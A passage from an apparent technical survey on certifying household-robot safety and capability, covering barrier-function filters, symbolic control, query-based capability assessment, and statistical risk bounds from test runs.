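for as long as h is negative, where γ (gamma) is a positive constant. The robot then arrives after at most 2√|h(0)|/γ seconds. If the target is 4 metres away and γ is 0.5, the robot must approach at 1 metre per second at first and arrives within 8 seconds. As soon as it enters the target, it switches to the next program.

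A test of this approach used three small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. One had to visit two targets and return to base. The other two then had to travel between the targets and the base indefinitely, while staying within communication range of each other and out of a danger zone. The translation gave three steps followed by two repeating ones. Each program took 10 to 15 milliseconds to solve, and the robots kept to the specification.

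The accompanying theorem guarantees that the robot satisfies the formula if every program along the way has a solution, but in the hallway one of them may not. Suppose the table is 4 metres away, directly behind the person, and the mug is 1 metre from the person. The progress condition requires the robot to move towards the table at 1 metre per second or more, and the barrier condition with α = 1 allows at most 0.5. No action satisfies both, even if the hallway is wide enough for the robot to go round the person, because each program covers only the present moment and a detour makes too little progress at first. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the situation where the filtered robot got stuck.

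### What gives way when constraints conflict

Srinivasan and Coogan offer two remedies, one of which applies to teams of robots. Suppose two robots have to reach different regions but must stay close together in a corridor where the signal is poor. One condition requires the leading robot to advance, while another requires it to turn back towards its partner. They replace the separate progress conditions with a single condition on a weighted sum of the two functions, which must rise at a minimum rate until both robots have arrived. One robot may then retreat for a while if the other advances enough. Since each function has an upper limit, the sum can't keep rising at that rate forever, so the robots must reach both regions in finite time.

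The other remedy is to relax the safety constraints according to priority. Each barrier condition gets a slack variable that measures how much the robot violates it, and the program minimises the weighted squares of these variables together with the control effort. Progress towards the goal remains a hard condition. In the paper's example, two forbidden regions enclose the goal, and the weights determine how far the robot cuts through each.

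For the tea robot, this would put delivery ahead of safety. The progress condition still requires 1 metre per second, so the slack on the person's barrier has to be at least 0.5, and the robot keeps driving. Raising the weight doesn't help, because the weights only matter when the robot can choose which constraint to break. Srinivasan and Coogan acknowledge that their theorem may not hold once the program is relaxed. A designer could make the half-metre rule hard and the delivery soft, but would then lose the proof that the robot delivers the tea.

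### Barriers that move with time

Barrier functions can also handle deadlines if they change with time. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, build one from a single demonstration. Let s(t) be a recorded path that satisfies the formula with robustness r, and let L be the most that the robustness can change per metre of deviation. Their barrier function is

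h(x, t) = r² − L²‖x − s(t)‖²

If the demonstration keeps the mug at least 0.6 metres from the person and ends exactly at its place on the table, r is 0.1. With L = 1, h is positive within 10 centimetres of the demonstrated position at each moment. A robot that stays inside this moving tube satisfies the formula. The tube moves on a fixed schedule, however, so a robot delayed for five seconds by a closed door would fall behind it. Like the basic quadratic program, the proof assumes unlimited control inputs.

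Earlier barrier methods covered only part of STL and handled nested requirements poorly, such as ◇[0,60] □[0,5] (e ≤ 0.1), under which the robot must bring the mug within a minute and then keep it in place for five seconds. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025) covers all of STL by computing the tube directly. The tube is a ball whose centre and radius change over time, chosen so that every path inside it satisfies the formula.

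The method cannot check infinitely many paths, so it checks samples and requires a margin at each one. If the quantities being checked change by at most 2 per unit of distance and every point lies within 0.01 of a sample, a margin above 0.02 at the samples proves that the condition holds everywhere in between. Das and colleagues demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot and a quadrotor.

### Symbolic control

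A local program can miss a detour, and a tube confines the robot to one corridor. *Symbolic control* avoids both problems by computing in advance what the robot should do from every part of the state space. Its "symbols" are cells of that space, not words. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Franka FR3, a seven-joint robot arm.

A grid over the arm's 14 joint variables would be far too large, so CSymPlan tracks only the position and velocity of the end-effector, the tool or gripper at the end of the arm. That takes six variables, and with 20 values for each, the grid has 64 million cells. This simplification works because a lower-level controller computes the force that cancels the arm's own dynamics, so the end-effector accelerates approximately as commanded. The designers treat the remaining error as a disturbance with a known bound.

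The computer then finds every cell that an action could lead to. Suppose the arm moves in one direction, and a cell covers positions from 1.0 to 1.1 metres and speeds from 0.4 to 0.5 metres per second. The action is to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared for 0.2 seconds, accurate to within 0.1 metres per second squared. The end-effector ends up between about 1.07 and 1.19 metres, at a speed between 0.28 and 0.42 metres per second. If all cells have the same size, that range touches two position cells and three speed cells, so the action has six possible successors. This is a deliberate overestimate. Some combinations of position and speed in those six cells may be impossible, but the arm cannot end up outside them as long as the braking error stays within its bound.

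Next, the computer works backwards from the goal. It starts with the cells that lie entirely inside the goal set. It then adds every safe cell that has at least one action whose possible successors are all in the set already, and repeats this. In symbols, with W as the set of winning cells when i steps have passed:

Wᵢ = goal cells ∪ {safe cells with an action whose successors all lie in Wᵢ₊₁}

A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe. In the braking example, the action qualifies only if all six successors are winning cells. The calculation resembles the one for the largest safety envelope, but it starts at the goal and adds cells outwards instead of removing states near danger. Every certified action therefore brings the arm at least one step closer to the goal, even in the worst case, so the arm cannot stand still forever in front of the person.

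The result is a table that lists an acceleration for each cell. A thousand times a second, the robot measures its state and looks up the acceleration for the cell containing it. It converts this into a force on the end-effector and then into torques for the seven joints, adding a term that controls the arm's posture. The proof also holds for the continuous motion because each action in the table is valid for every state in its cell.

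Such a table normally records only whether the goal is safely reachable from each state. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes a standard formulation whose value is zero wherever the goal is safely reachable and infinite everywhere else. A state that barely meets this condition gets the same value as one that meets it by a wide margin, whereas STL robustness would distinguish them.

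### Goals that arrive at runtime

In the simulated setup, building the table took 290 seconds, 75 for the grid and its successors and 215 for the backward calculation. Changing the goal or the obstacles invalidates the certificate, which may be acceptable in a factory cell but not in a kitchen.

CSymPlan's online version keeps the grid and the successors, which don't depend on the task, and repeats only the backward calculation. The robot sends a server its current state, the target region, the obstacles and a number of steps. The server returns a short series of certified acceleration commands, which the robot stores and executes while it requests the next series. Before using each command, the robot checks that its position and speed are still close to those for which the server certified that command. If they aren't, the robot discards the command and sends a new request.

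If the current cell is not a winning cell, the server returns no action. The robot then either stops the task or holds its last certified position and queries the server again, possibly with a larger target within preset limits. Holding still is sensible, but the certificate doesn't cover it. A person could walk into a stationary arm, and Narendra and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which no winning action exists or the surroundings change before a new certificate arrives. The Simplex architecture's requirement is stronger because its fallback must keep the machine safe from every state in the envelope.

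The authors ran 150 online trials in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator. Fifty involved reaching into shelves, fifty a three-dimensional maze and fifty a moving obstacle. The arm reached and held its goal in 98%, 94% and 90% of these respectively, or 94% overall. The other 6% ended in a safe stop or a timeout, and there were no safety violations. The authors compared this with five other methods under the same task definitions and limits:

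| Method | Goal reached | Violation | Stopped or timed out | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSymPlan | 94% | 0% | 6% | 155 ms |
| Repeated optimisation over a short horizon | 91% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 38 ms |
| Random sampling of action sequences | 88% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 22 ms |
| Neural network trained on example runs | 86% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 1.4 ms |
| Barrier-function filter | 83% | 1.3% | 15.7% | 3.1 ms |
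| Path planner with a tracking controller | 74% | 9.3% | 16.7% | 210 ms |

The comparison with the barrier-function filter is the most relevant to the case for certified controllers. The filter committed violations in two of 150 trials (1.3%), too few to show that CSymPlan is safer. The two methods differ more in how many tasks they leave unfinished, and the authors note that the filter can get stuck in mazes. This fits the argument that a filter's main weakness is reaching the goal, though the authors ran the competing methods themselves and may have tuned their own more carefully.

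They also ran 30 trials on a real arm that mapped obstacles with depth sensing. The arm succeeded in all ten fast reaching tasks, nine of ten tasks with a moving obstacle and eight of ten in a maze with changing walls. The other three trials ended in safe stops. There were again no violations, although 30 trials without one establish only that the violation rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

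### What the certificate leaves out

CSymPlan certifies only the position and velocity of the end-effector, so the arm's elbow could hit the person without violating the specification. The state also omits orientation, so the specification can't express the rule about keeping a full mug level. The method handles reach-avoid tasks, or several in a row, and the paper leaves LTL and STL to future work.

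Narendra and colleagues set the error bounds conservatively, using recordings of how far the arm's acceleration and estimated state deviated during representative motions. A load heavier than any in the recordings might produce errors beyond these bounds, and the proof would then no longer apply to the arm. In the maze with changing walls, the largest tracking error was 6.0 centimetres, while the end-effector's smallest distance to a wall averaged 3.5 centimetres. An error of that size towards a wall could have caused a collision.

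The map of obstacles must also stay valid until the next certificate. On the real arm, the map was on average 78 milliseconds old when the robot sent a request, and the calculation took another 153 milliseconds. In the combined time, a hand moving at 1 metre per second covers about 23 centimetres. To allow for this, the safety margin would have to be at least that wide, which would close many of the narrow passages where the method does well.

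A certified controller can supervise a learned one instead of replacing it. In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) have a robot arm follow motions learned from human demonstrations, such as handwriting. A symbolic controller overrides the ordinary command when it would be unsafe or prevent the arm from reaching its goal, and ranks the certified alternatives to keep the change small. This controller can finish the task, unlike a fallback that only stops the machine.

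Unlike a fixed filter, the supervisor needs a new calculation for each goal. It also needs a goal that someone can mark as a region in space. "Put the mug there" qualifies, but "fold this shirt" does not, because the state would have to describe the shape of the cloth, which takes far more than six variables.

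## Assessing what a system can do before giving it a task

Nobody can use symbolic control to certify that a robot will fold a shirt, but a robot with a learned policy may still be able to fold one. Its owner wants to know whether it can fold a particular shirt on a particular table, and what is likely to happen if it fails.

A safety envelope doesn't show whether a robot can do a task, because it doesn't cover reaching the goal. A certificate does, but only for one task in a model that an engineer wrote, and most owners could not write such a model of their own homes. What the robot can do can also change with every software update, and an owner who doesn't know about a change may keep giving it tasks it can no longer do. Knowing a robot's limits can prevent harm that a filter can't. For example, a nurse who knows that the hospital robot confuses certain rooms won't send it to them with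 medication.

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) compares assessing a robot to questioning a delivery person. A customer might ask whether the person would carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and a "yes" in summer would be worrying. The researchers question a robot by having it carry out instructions in a simulator and observing the result. The robot doesn't have to understand or explain its own abilities, and the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal its software.

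### Learning a description from queries

The method needs a list of the instructions the system accepts, a simulator in which the system can carry them out, and a set of conditions that the user understands, such as "the gripper is empty". Each condition comes with a small program that checks whether it holds in a given state of the simulator. The method then describes every instruction by its *preconditions*, which must hold before the system can carry it out, and its *effects*, which are the conditions it changes.

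An instruction's precondition may require a condition to be true, require it to be false, or place no requirement on it. The instruction may then make the condition true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations for each condition and instruction, two of which are redundant. Even two instructions and five conditions allow 7¹⁰ possible descriptions, or about 280 million.

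The algorithm therefore fills in one detail at a time. It starts with an empty description, picks a condition and a place for it, and creates three candidates, one for each way the condition could appear there. For each pair of candidates, a planner searches for a query, which consists of a starting state and a sequence of instructions for which the two predict different outcomes. The system runs the sequence in the simulator, and the algorithm records how many instructions it completed and the state it ended in. The algorithm then discards a candidate whose prediction doesn't match this result. Since the candidates are still incomplete, rejecting one also rejects the three descriptions that would add one detail to it, the nine that would add two, and so on.

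Suppose the tea robot accepts the instruction "pick up the mug", and the tester wants to know whether two conditions are preconditions: "the robot is at the counter" and "the gripper is empty". Each may have to be true, may have to be false or may not matter, so there are nine candidates. Three queries settle the question:

| Starting state | Result | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| At the counter, gripper empty | Picks up the mug | 4 |
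| At the counter, gripper holding a plate | Fails | 2 |
| Away from the counter, gripper empty | Fails | 1 |

The first query succeeds with the robot at the counter and its gripper empty, which rules out every candidate that requires the robot to be away from the counter or holding something. The next query changes only the gripper, so its failure shows that the gripper must be empty. Two candidates remain, and only one of them requires the robot to be at the counter. Repeating the first query wouldn't distinguish them, because both predict success. Their predictions differ only when the robot is away from the counter with an empty gripper, so the planner has to find that state.

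A query can also contain several instructions. In an example from the paper, a delivery robot has to load the same package into a truck twice. It completes only the first loading, because the package is then no longer at the loading point.

Sometimes the system fails partway for a reason that neither candidate includes yet, so the result doesn't rule out either one. The algorithm then searches for a state in which the failed instruction works and tests individual conditions from there.

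Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten standard planning problems. It needed 17 queries for the smallest, which had five conditions and three instructions, and 535 for the largest, which had 100 conditions and ten instructions. A competing method that learns from recorded behaviour sometimes came close to the correct description sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so a user could not have known when to stop. That method had only random three-step recordings to learn from, and might have done better with more informative ones.

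The algorithm also found the correct description in two simulated puzzle games that showed their states only as images. It needed an average of 201 queries for one and 252 for the other. The researchers themselves wrote the image classifiers that recognised each condition.

### When the description is correct

The accompanying theorem guarantees that the algorithm finishes and that every description it returns is functionally equivalent to the system's true model. It assumes that an instruction has the same result each time it is carried out in the same state, that the true model can be expressed in the user's vocabulary with preconditions joined only by "and", and that the programs that check the conditions are correct. The guarantee covers only the simulator, so the description may not hold for the real machine.

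The vocabulary is a particular weakness in a home. If the tea robot spills tea as it lifts the mug, the tester's description will include the spill only if the vocabulary has a condition that the spill makes false, such as "the mug is full". A missing term may also break the theorem's assumptions. If the robot can grasp the mug only when the handle faces the robot, and the vocabulary has no term for the handle, the same instruction will sometimes work and sometimes fail in what looks like the same state.

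### Capabilities that have no name

A user may not be able to work out what a robot can do from its basic instructions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a program that uses keystrokes to play a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. A user who knows what every key does still doesn't know whether the program can defeat the monster, because that depends on how well it plans.

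Their method gives the program random tasks and records the states it passes through. It translates these states into the user's vocabulary and removes repetitions, so a long series of keystrokes may shrink to a single change, such as "the monster is no longer alive". It treats each change as a candidate capability and merges candidates that differ only in the objects involved. It then uses queries to complete each capability's preconditions and effects. No instruction corresponds directly to such a capability, so each query gives the program a series of states and checks whether it can get from each one to the next.

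The researchers tried this on four games, then used the Zelda game to test whether the results help people. They recruited 108 participants and analysed the answers of 84. Of these, 41 had read what the keys do, and 43 had read descriptions of six discovered capabilities. Everyone answered five questions about how the program could get from one pictured situation to another. The group that read the capability descriptions was significantly faster on all five and gave more correct answers. Part of this advantage may come from the answer options, since a plan made of capabilities is usually shorter than one made of keystrokes.

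The guarantees for this method again assume that actions have predictable results and that the state is fully visible. The system must also be able to move between any two states that the vocabulary describes in the same way. That assumption fails if "the robot is in the kitchen" covers both sides of a child gate that the robot can't pass. Even when the assumptions hold, the method is certain to find every capability only as the number of recordings approaches infinity, so the robot may have capabilities that aren't on the list.

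### Uncertain outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the query method to instructions with several possible outcomes. In the paper's example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge and it is at the item's location. It has a 70% chance of picking up the item and a 20% chance of running out of charge. Otherwise, nothing happens.

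With a description of this kind, a user can estimate how capable the robot is at tasks nobody has tested. If the robot tries again whenever nothing happens, it eventually picks up the item with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. It clears a table with two items about 60% of the time, assuming it never fails when carrying them or putting them down. The description also shows why the robot fails, so the owner knows a better battery would help more than a better gripper.

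The method, called QACE, uses small policies as queries because a fixed sequence of instructions makes little sense when the outcome of each step is uncertain. One policy has the robot pick up an item if its arm is empty, move to the dishwasher if it is holding something, and put the item down once it gets there. The robot runs each policy several times (five in the experiments). QACE first works out which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities from how often each occurred.

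If the tester's vocabulary contains only some of the conditions in the true model, the learned description is guaranteed to include no impossible outcomes, but it may leave out real ones. If the vocabulary contains all of the conditions, the description also includes every real outcome. The estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of runs per query grows, provided the tester can tell the outcomes apart in at least one state. A finite number of runs can miss rare outcomes. If the robot drops a mug on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will include no drop, and the estimated probability would then be zero.

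In tests on five simulated systems, including the café robot and a robot that helps in emergencies, QACE learned models almost identical to the true ones. Four of the tests also compared it with GLIB, a method that learns by setting itself varied goals. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB took to reach its best accuracy, and it was faster on three of the four systems. GLIB was slightly ahead on the fourth, a warehouse robot with only two capabilities, which GLIB could learn from a few examples.

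These results apply to fully visible surroundings that change only when the robot acts. In the hallway, a person also moves, so a measured probability of a safe delivery would depend on how people behaved in the simulator.

### After a software update

An update may change only a few entries in the description, so testing everything again can be wasteful. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery before an update but needs a full one afterward. Mission planners who don't know about the change would struggle to collect enough samples.

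Lost abilities are harder to notice than new ones. If the rover collects a sample in a state where the old description rules this out, the recording shows that something has changed. But if the rover can no longer collect samples at half charge, a recording of its successful actions contains no sign of the loss. Nayyar and colleagues therefore have the system plan the shortest route to its goals. If the route has more steps than the old description requires, the system has probably lost an ability. Their algorithm, DAAISy, marks the entries in the description that may have changed and queries the system only about those.

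The tests of DAAISy used six standard planning problems, with a recording of just ten actions for each. When half the entries had changed, DAAISy needed 61 queries for the rover problem, while the original method needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. For the smallest problem, DAAISy needed 6.5 queries on average instead of 15.

The saving comes with lower accuracy, because DAAISy treats an entry as possibly changed only when the recording conflicts with the old description. When every entry had changed, it still got at least half of them right in all six problems. The original method eventually gets everything right. Nayyar and colleagues show that DAAISy would too if the recordings revealed every change, but a user has no way of knowing whether they do. For a safety check, the most dangerous error is an unnoticed loss of ability, since the owner will go on relying on the old description.

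A full reassessment may also be quick. In the original experiments, each query for the rover problem took about 5 milliseconds, so 370 queries took roughly two seconds. DAAISy's saving in queries matters more when each one needs a slow physics simulation or a real robot.

### Success rates and how people read them

The query method suits robots that combine distinct skills. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Such a robot accepts almost any sentence as an instruction, so there is no short list of instructions to describe. Researchers usually report a success rate instead, the share of trials in which the robot completed a task. They can measure it on the real robot without a special vocabulary.

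However, a success rate depends on the mix of situations in the trials. Suppose the tea robot makes 100 deliveries, 25 of them with a full mug, and spills 20 of the full mugs but completes every other delivery. Its success rate is 80%, but a user who fills the mug can expect it to succeed only 20% of the time. A capability description that includes the condition "the mug is full" would separate the two cases. It would also let a planner work out the odds of success for a new combination of skills, which can't be read directly from the success rate for a different task.

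Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without a background in robotics interpret task success rates. They recruited 112 participants online and excluded 11. Each participant judged 16 household tasks that real robots had attempted in published evaluations, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. Before each task, participants saw either no information or some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure on that similar task. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to its real success rate.

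Participants were more comfortable with the robot doing a task in their home when its success rate was higher, as experts would expect. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, but most participants still found them useful. 63% found the estimated failure useful and 71% the failure on a similar task, compared with 79% and 84% for the two success rates. Describing a likely failure can help a user prepare, as in the paper's example of someone who knows that the robot may drop a vase and stands ready to catch it.

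The participants were not as good at judging what a success rate implies. When they were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, so it would fail roughly one time in four. The estimated rate was the only information that significantly improved their predictions, raising their accuracy to 61.9%. Always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of trials on average. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

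Conditions in the study were also more favourable than in a home. The "estimates" were real results that the researchers presented as the robot's predictions, so they were probably more accurate than a robot's predictions about an unfamiliar task would be. Three people had matched similar tasks by hand, because this was more consistent than the automatic methods the researchers tried. A household robot would have to find similar tasks by itself, and 19 participants said the value of information about them depended on how similar the tasks were.

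In a smaller study with 14 people, Sheidlower and colleagues had a robot arm repeatedly try to put cans of soup on a shelf in a university lobby. One participant worried about a can falling on their ceramic tile floor, and another asked whether a failure would damage "anything or anyone". A success rate doesn't show whether failures cause damage, because it counts both a can left on the table and a can dropped on someone's foot simply as failures.

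### Accept, ask or refuse

When a request arrives, a planner can use the capability description to search for a plan that leads from the current state to the goal. The robot can accept the task if the planner finds one whose preconditions hold and whose predicted risk is within the limit ε. The required chance of success depends on the task. A 60% chance of clearing both items from a table may be good enough if they are plastic cups, but not if they are cups of hot tea.

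The robot should ask the user when it lacks information that would change its assessment, such as whether the mug is full. It should also ask for help when the user can satisfy an unmet precondition, such as by taking the plate out of its gripper. Sheidlower and colleagues note that when the chance of success is low, a user may decide to watch the robot closely, teach it or not have it attempt the task. If no plan meets the requirements and the user can't help, the robot should refuse. This decision concerns only what the robot can do, not whether it should obey a hazardous command.

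*Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule, although its system creates practice tasks for robots and doesn't handle users' requests. Each check of a new task returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown", and the system accepts the task only if every required check passes. If no check has failed but at least one has returned "unknown", the task stays pending. The same rule would stop a household robot from treating missing information as permission.

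Refusing a task requires more care than accepting one, because a failed search shows only that a particular planner found no solution with the skills and time it had. One successful run in a simulator, by contrast, shows that the task is possible there in the tested configuration, though not that it will succeed reliably.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show why this assessment matters. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 38% of the kitchen tasks it attempted in simulation. The researchers attributed failures on another 38% to the agent's trouble with planning, grasping and recovering from errors. They attributed 12% to software interface problems and the remaining 12% to possible flaws in the tasks. Those last tasks may still be possible, since an object too wide for the gripper may have a handle. In a separate inspection of 400 generated tasks, the researchers had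 a continuous successful run for only 35, and the other 365 remained unresolved.

A planner can prove that no plan exists by checking every possibility in a finite description of the task, but the proof may not hold in practice if the description is inaccurate. A robot arm may still be able to reach its goal when a symbolic controller finds no certified action, because the controller overestimates the range of states each action could lead to.

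If the robot wrongly concludes that it can't deliver the tea, its owner has to fetch the tea. The same mistake is more serious when someone relies on the robot's inability. A parent who is told that the robot "can't" open the child gate may leave a toddler behind the gate, even though the assessment showed only that the robot hadn't yet found a way to open it.

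## Combining capability estimates and runtime enforcement in one risk bound

A capability assessment shows an owner what a robot will probably manage, but it doesn't stop a run that goes wrong. A safety filter intervenes during the run, and its proof holds as long as the robot's errors stay within the margins the engineers assumed. The same trials can measure both the robot's capability and those errors. A manufacturer that runs them can state a risk bound, an upper limit on the probability of violating the constraint during one task, with a confidence level.

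### From the request to the filtered action

Suppose an owner asks the tea robot to take a mug of tea to the table at the end of the hallway. The robot first needs a formal specification, which requires the tea to arrive within 60 seconds, the mug to stay at least half a metre from people, and the probability of breaking the distance rule to be at most 2% per trip.

The manufacturer has already tested such trips in simulation and on real robots. It recorded how often the tea arrived and how far the robot's behaviour departed from the filter's model. Suppose the gap to a person never closed more than 0.1 metres per second faster than the model predicted, and the measured gap never exceeded the true gap by more than 0.05 metres. The planner uses these records to estimate the chance of success and the risk. The robot then accepts the task, asks for help or refuses.

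If the robot accepts, the measured errors become margins in the filter. The barrier condition limited the approach speed u to αh, where h is the gap minus half a metre. With both margins, the limit becomes

u ≤ α(h − 0.05) − 0.1

At a distance of 1 metre, with α = 1 per second, the permitted speed falls from 0.5 to 0.35 metres per second. The filter applies this limit to every action during the trip.

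A monitor compares each predicted state with the next measured one. If they differ by more than the margin, the proof no longer applies, and the fallback controller takes over. The monitor also counts the trips on which this happens. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of four or more such trips in 100 is only about 2%, so a manufacturer that sees four should widen the margin and test again.

Changes to the robot also require new tests. The filter's proof still holds after an update to the main controller, but the measurements used to set the margins may no longer apply. A new policy may take the robot across rugs that the old one avoided, where its wheels may slip more.

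### Why the filter has to be on during the tests

A filter changes what the robot can do. In the example, the filter stops the robot from moving any closer once the measured gap is 0.65 metres. If a person in a narrow hallway leaves only 0.6 metres, the filter will always block the robot, which could otherwise pass every time.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case of this. A simulated vehicle that could not stop had to steer around two obstacles to reach its goal. The filter could hand control to a backup controller, which made the vehicle circle in a safe area. With a failure limit of 5% per decision, the vehicle reached its goal in about 7.5 seconds on average, but with a limit of 1%, the backup controller was in charge the whole time and the vehicle never got there. This problem would not have shown up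 in tests with the filter off.

The filter can also improve the success rate. In the same paper, a simulated racing car was tested under disturbances based on recorded driving data, and it safely completed 76% of its half laps without the filter and 92% with it. A car that leaves the track doesn't finish, so staying safe was necessary for success in this task.

Errors also depend on the filter, because it makes the robot brake and swerve near people, and wheels slip more in hard braking than in steady driving. Engineers therefore need one batch of trials to choose the margins and a second, run with those margins in place, to check them.

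### What a series of clean runs supports

The rule of thumb that 300 clean runs put the risk below about 1% comes from an exact formula. After N independent runs without a failure, an engineer can conclude that the probability of a failure in one run is at most ε, with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

For ε = 1% and N = 299, (1 − ε)ᴺ is 0.0495, so the confidence is just over 95%. With 298 runs, it is just under 95%. This confidence describes the test, not any one robot. Of all the robots that fail in more than 1% of runs, at most one in 20 would pass.

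Narendra and colleagues completed 150 simulated trials without a violation. By this formula, those trials support a limit of about 2% for an equal mix of the three kinds of task. The 50 trials with a moving obstacle support a weaker limit of 5.8%.

The formula also requires the engineer to fix the number of runs beforehand. Someone who keeps testing until they get 299 clean runs in a row will eventually pass almost any robot. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same 1% bound at 95% confidence. If the engineer repairs the fault that caused a failure, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different machine.

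### Turning the largest observed error into a margin

The tea robot's margin of 0.1 metres per second was the largest error in its trials, but the error on a later trip could be larger. The same formula bounds the probability of this. Let e be the error size that a new trip exceeds with probability ε. The chance that all N observed errors fall below e is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Otherwise, the largest observed error is at least e, so a new trip exceeds that largest error with probability at most ε.

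In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) applied this result to small wheeled robots. They compared the robots' movements with a simple model 600 times and took the largest difference as the margin. With 95% confidence, the difference in a new comparison exceeds that margin at most 0.5% of the time. A further 1,800 comparisons were consistent with this bound.

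But their figure applies to a single time step, and their runs lasted up to 200 steps. If the steps are independent, a failure rate of 1% per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 steps, as does a rate of 0.5% over 200 steps. If they aren't independent, the chance for the 1% rate over 100 steps could be anywhere from 1% (when all the failures fall in the same runs) to 100%.

If an engineer bounds each step separately, keeping the risk to 1% over a 100-step run requires a rate of 0.01% per step, which takes about 30,000 independent observations to establish. It's easier to treat the whole run as the unit. The engineer records the largest error in each of 299 runs and uses the maximum as the margin. With 95% confidence, the chance that the error exceeds this margin at any point in a new run is then at most 1%. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long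 as the runs are independent.

### A risk budget for one run

The filter is proven to prevent violations if the model error and the perception error each stay within their margins and at least one available action always meets the constraints. A violation therefore requires at least one of these three conditions to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, even if the failures tend to occur together.

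| Event during one run | Probability at most | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model error outside its margin | 1% | 408 |
| Perception error outside its margin | 0.5% | 817 |
| No feasible safe action | 0.2% | 2,046 |
| Any of the three | 1.7% | |

The engineer needs more runs than the earlier formula gives for 95% confidence because each of the three estimates could be wrong. To keep the chance of any mistake below 5%, the engineer allows each estimate a third of that, or 1.67%. The number of runs for each estimate is then ln(0.05/3)/ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

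Reaching 1.7% this way takes far more tests than running complete robots on complete trips, where 175 clean runs would support the same figure. The budget is still useful because its entries can come from different kinds of test. Engineers can test perception by replaying camera recordings from 817 separate trips, and look for states with no safe action in 2,046 simulated runs. Only the 408 runs for the model error need a moving robot. After replacing a camera, engineers may be able to keep the model error entry and repeat the perception test. But the tests have to reflect the final design. Enlarging the first margin leaves the filter fewer permitted actions, so engineers who do this have to check the third entry again.

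The limit of 1.7% meets the owner's requirement of 2%, but it is weak for daily use. At three trips a day, it allows up to about 19 violations a year. A violation means that the mug came closer than half a metre, which is usually harmless. The true number may also be far lower, since the sum counts every excessive error as a violation, even in an empty hallway. To limit violations to an average of one a year, the manufacturer would need about 3,300 clean runs of the complete robot. The budget covers only the events listed in it, so a crash of the computer that runs the filter would need its own entry.

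### Barrier functions for random disturbances

The filter described so far is designed for the worst error within the margin at every moment. Probabilistic barrier functions account for how likely each error is. They usually let the robot move more freely, but they require a known or estimated distribution of the disturbances.

A *stochastic barrier function* B runs in the opposite direction from h. It is never negative, and it reaches 1 at the edge of the safety envelope. The controller limits how fast B may rise on average. Suppose B starts at 0.5 and its average never rises. Then at most half of all runs can reach 1, because if more did, the average would be above 0.5. More generally, if B starts at γ and the controller allows a small average rise β, a standard result limits the risk over a time T to

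1 − (1 − γ)e^(−βT)

provided a second constant in the barrier condition is at least as large as β. With γ = 0.5, β = 0.01 per second and T = 1 second, this gives 0.505.

Because the formula doesn't include the strength of the noise, a robot that starts at B = 0.5 can never get a risk bound below 50%, even if the disturbances are tiny. In *Safety Under Uncertainty*, Black, Fainekos and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot that had to stay in a circle while its ordinary controller steered it towards a goal outside. The formula gave a risk bound of 0.505 with one setting and 0.990 with another. In 100,000 runs with each setting, the robot never left the circle.

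Their *risk-aware barrier function* takes the noise into account. It splits the change in B into the part that follows from the robot's own steering and the part that comes from noise. The controller adds up the first part as the run goes on. For a run of one second, the risk is at most

1 − erf((1 − γ − I)/(√2 η))

where I is the highest value that this running total reaches, η is the largest effect the noise can have on B, and erf is a standard function for calculating probabilities of normally distributed noise. With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.006, a risk limit of 1% allows a total of about 0.485. The robot may thus steer until B is about 0.985 on average, which is very close to the edge.

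When Black and colleagues set the limit to 0.505, the robot left the circle in 45.8% of runs. With a limit of 0.010, the robot left it in about 0.01% of runs.

A prediction is *calibrated* if events with a predicted probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time. To be valid, a risk bound only has to be at least as high as the true risk. Both limits were valid. The limit of 0.505 was also nearly calibrated, but the limit of 0.010 was 100 times the measured rate. A bound that loose does no harm as a guarantee, but it can distort the decision to accept a task. An owner who tolerates a risk of 0.5% would have to refuse the task with the 0.010 limit, although its true risk is about 0.01%.

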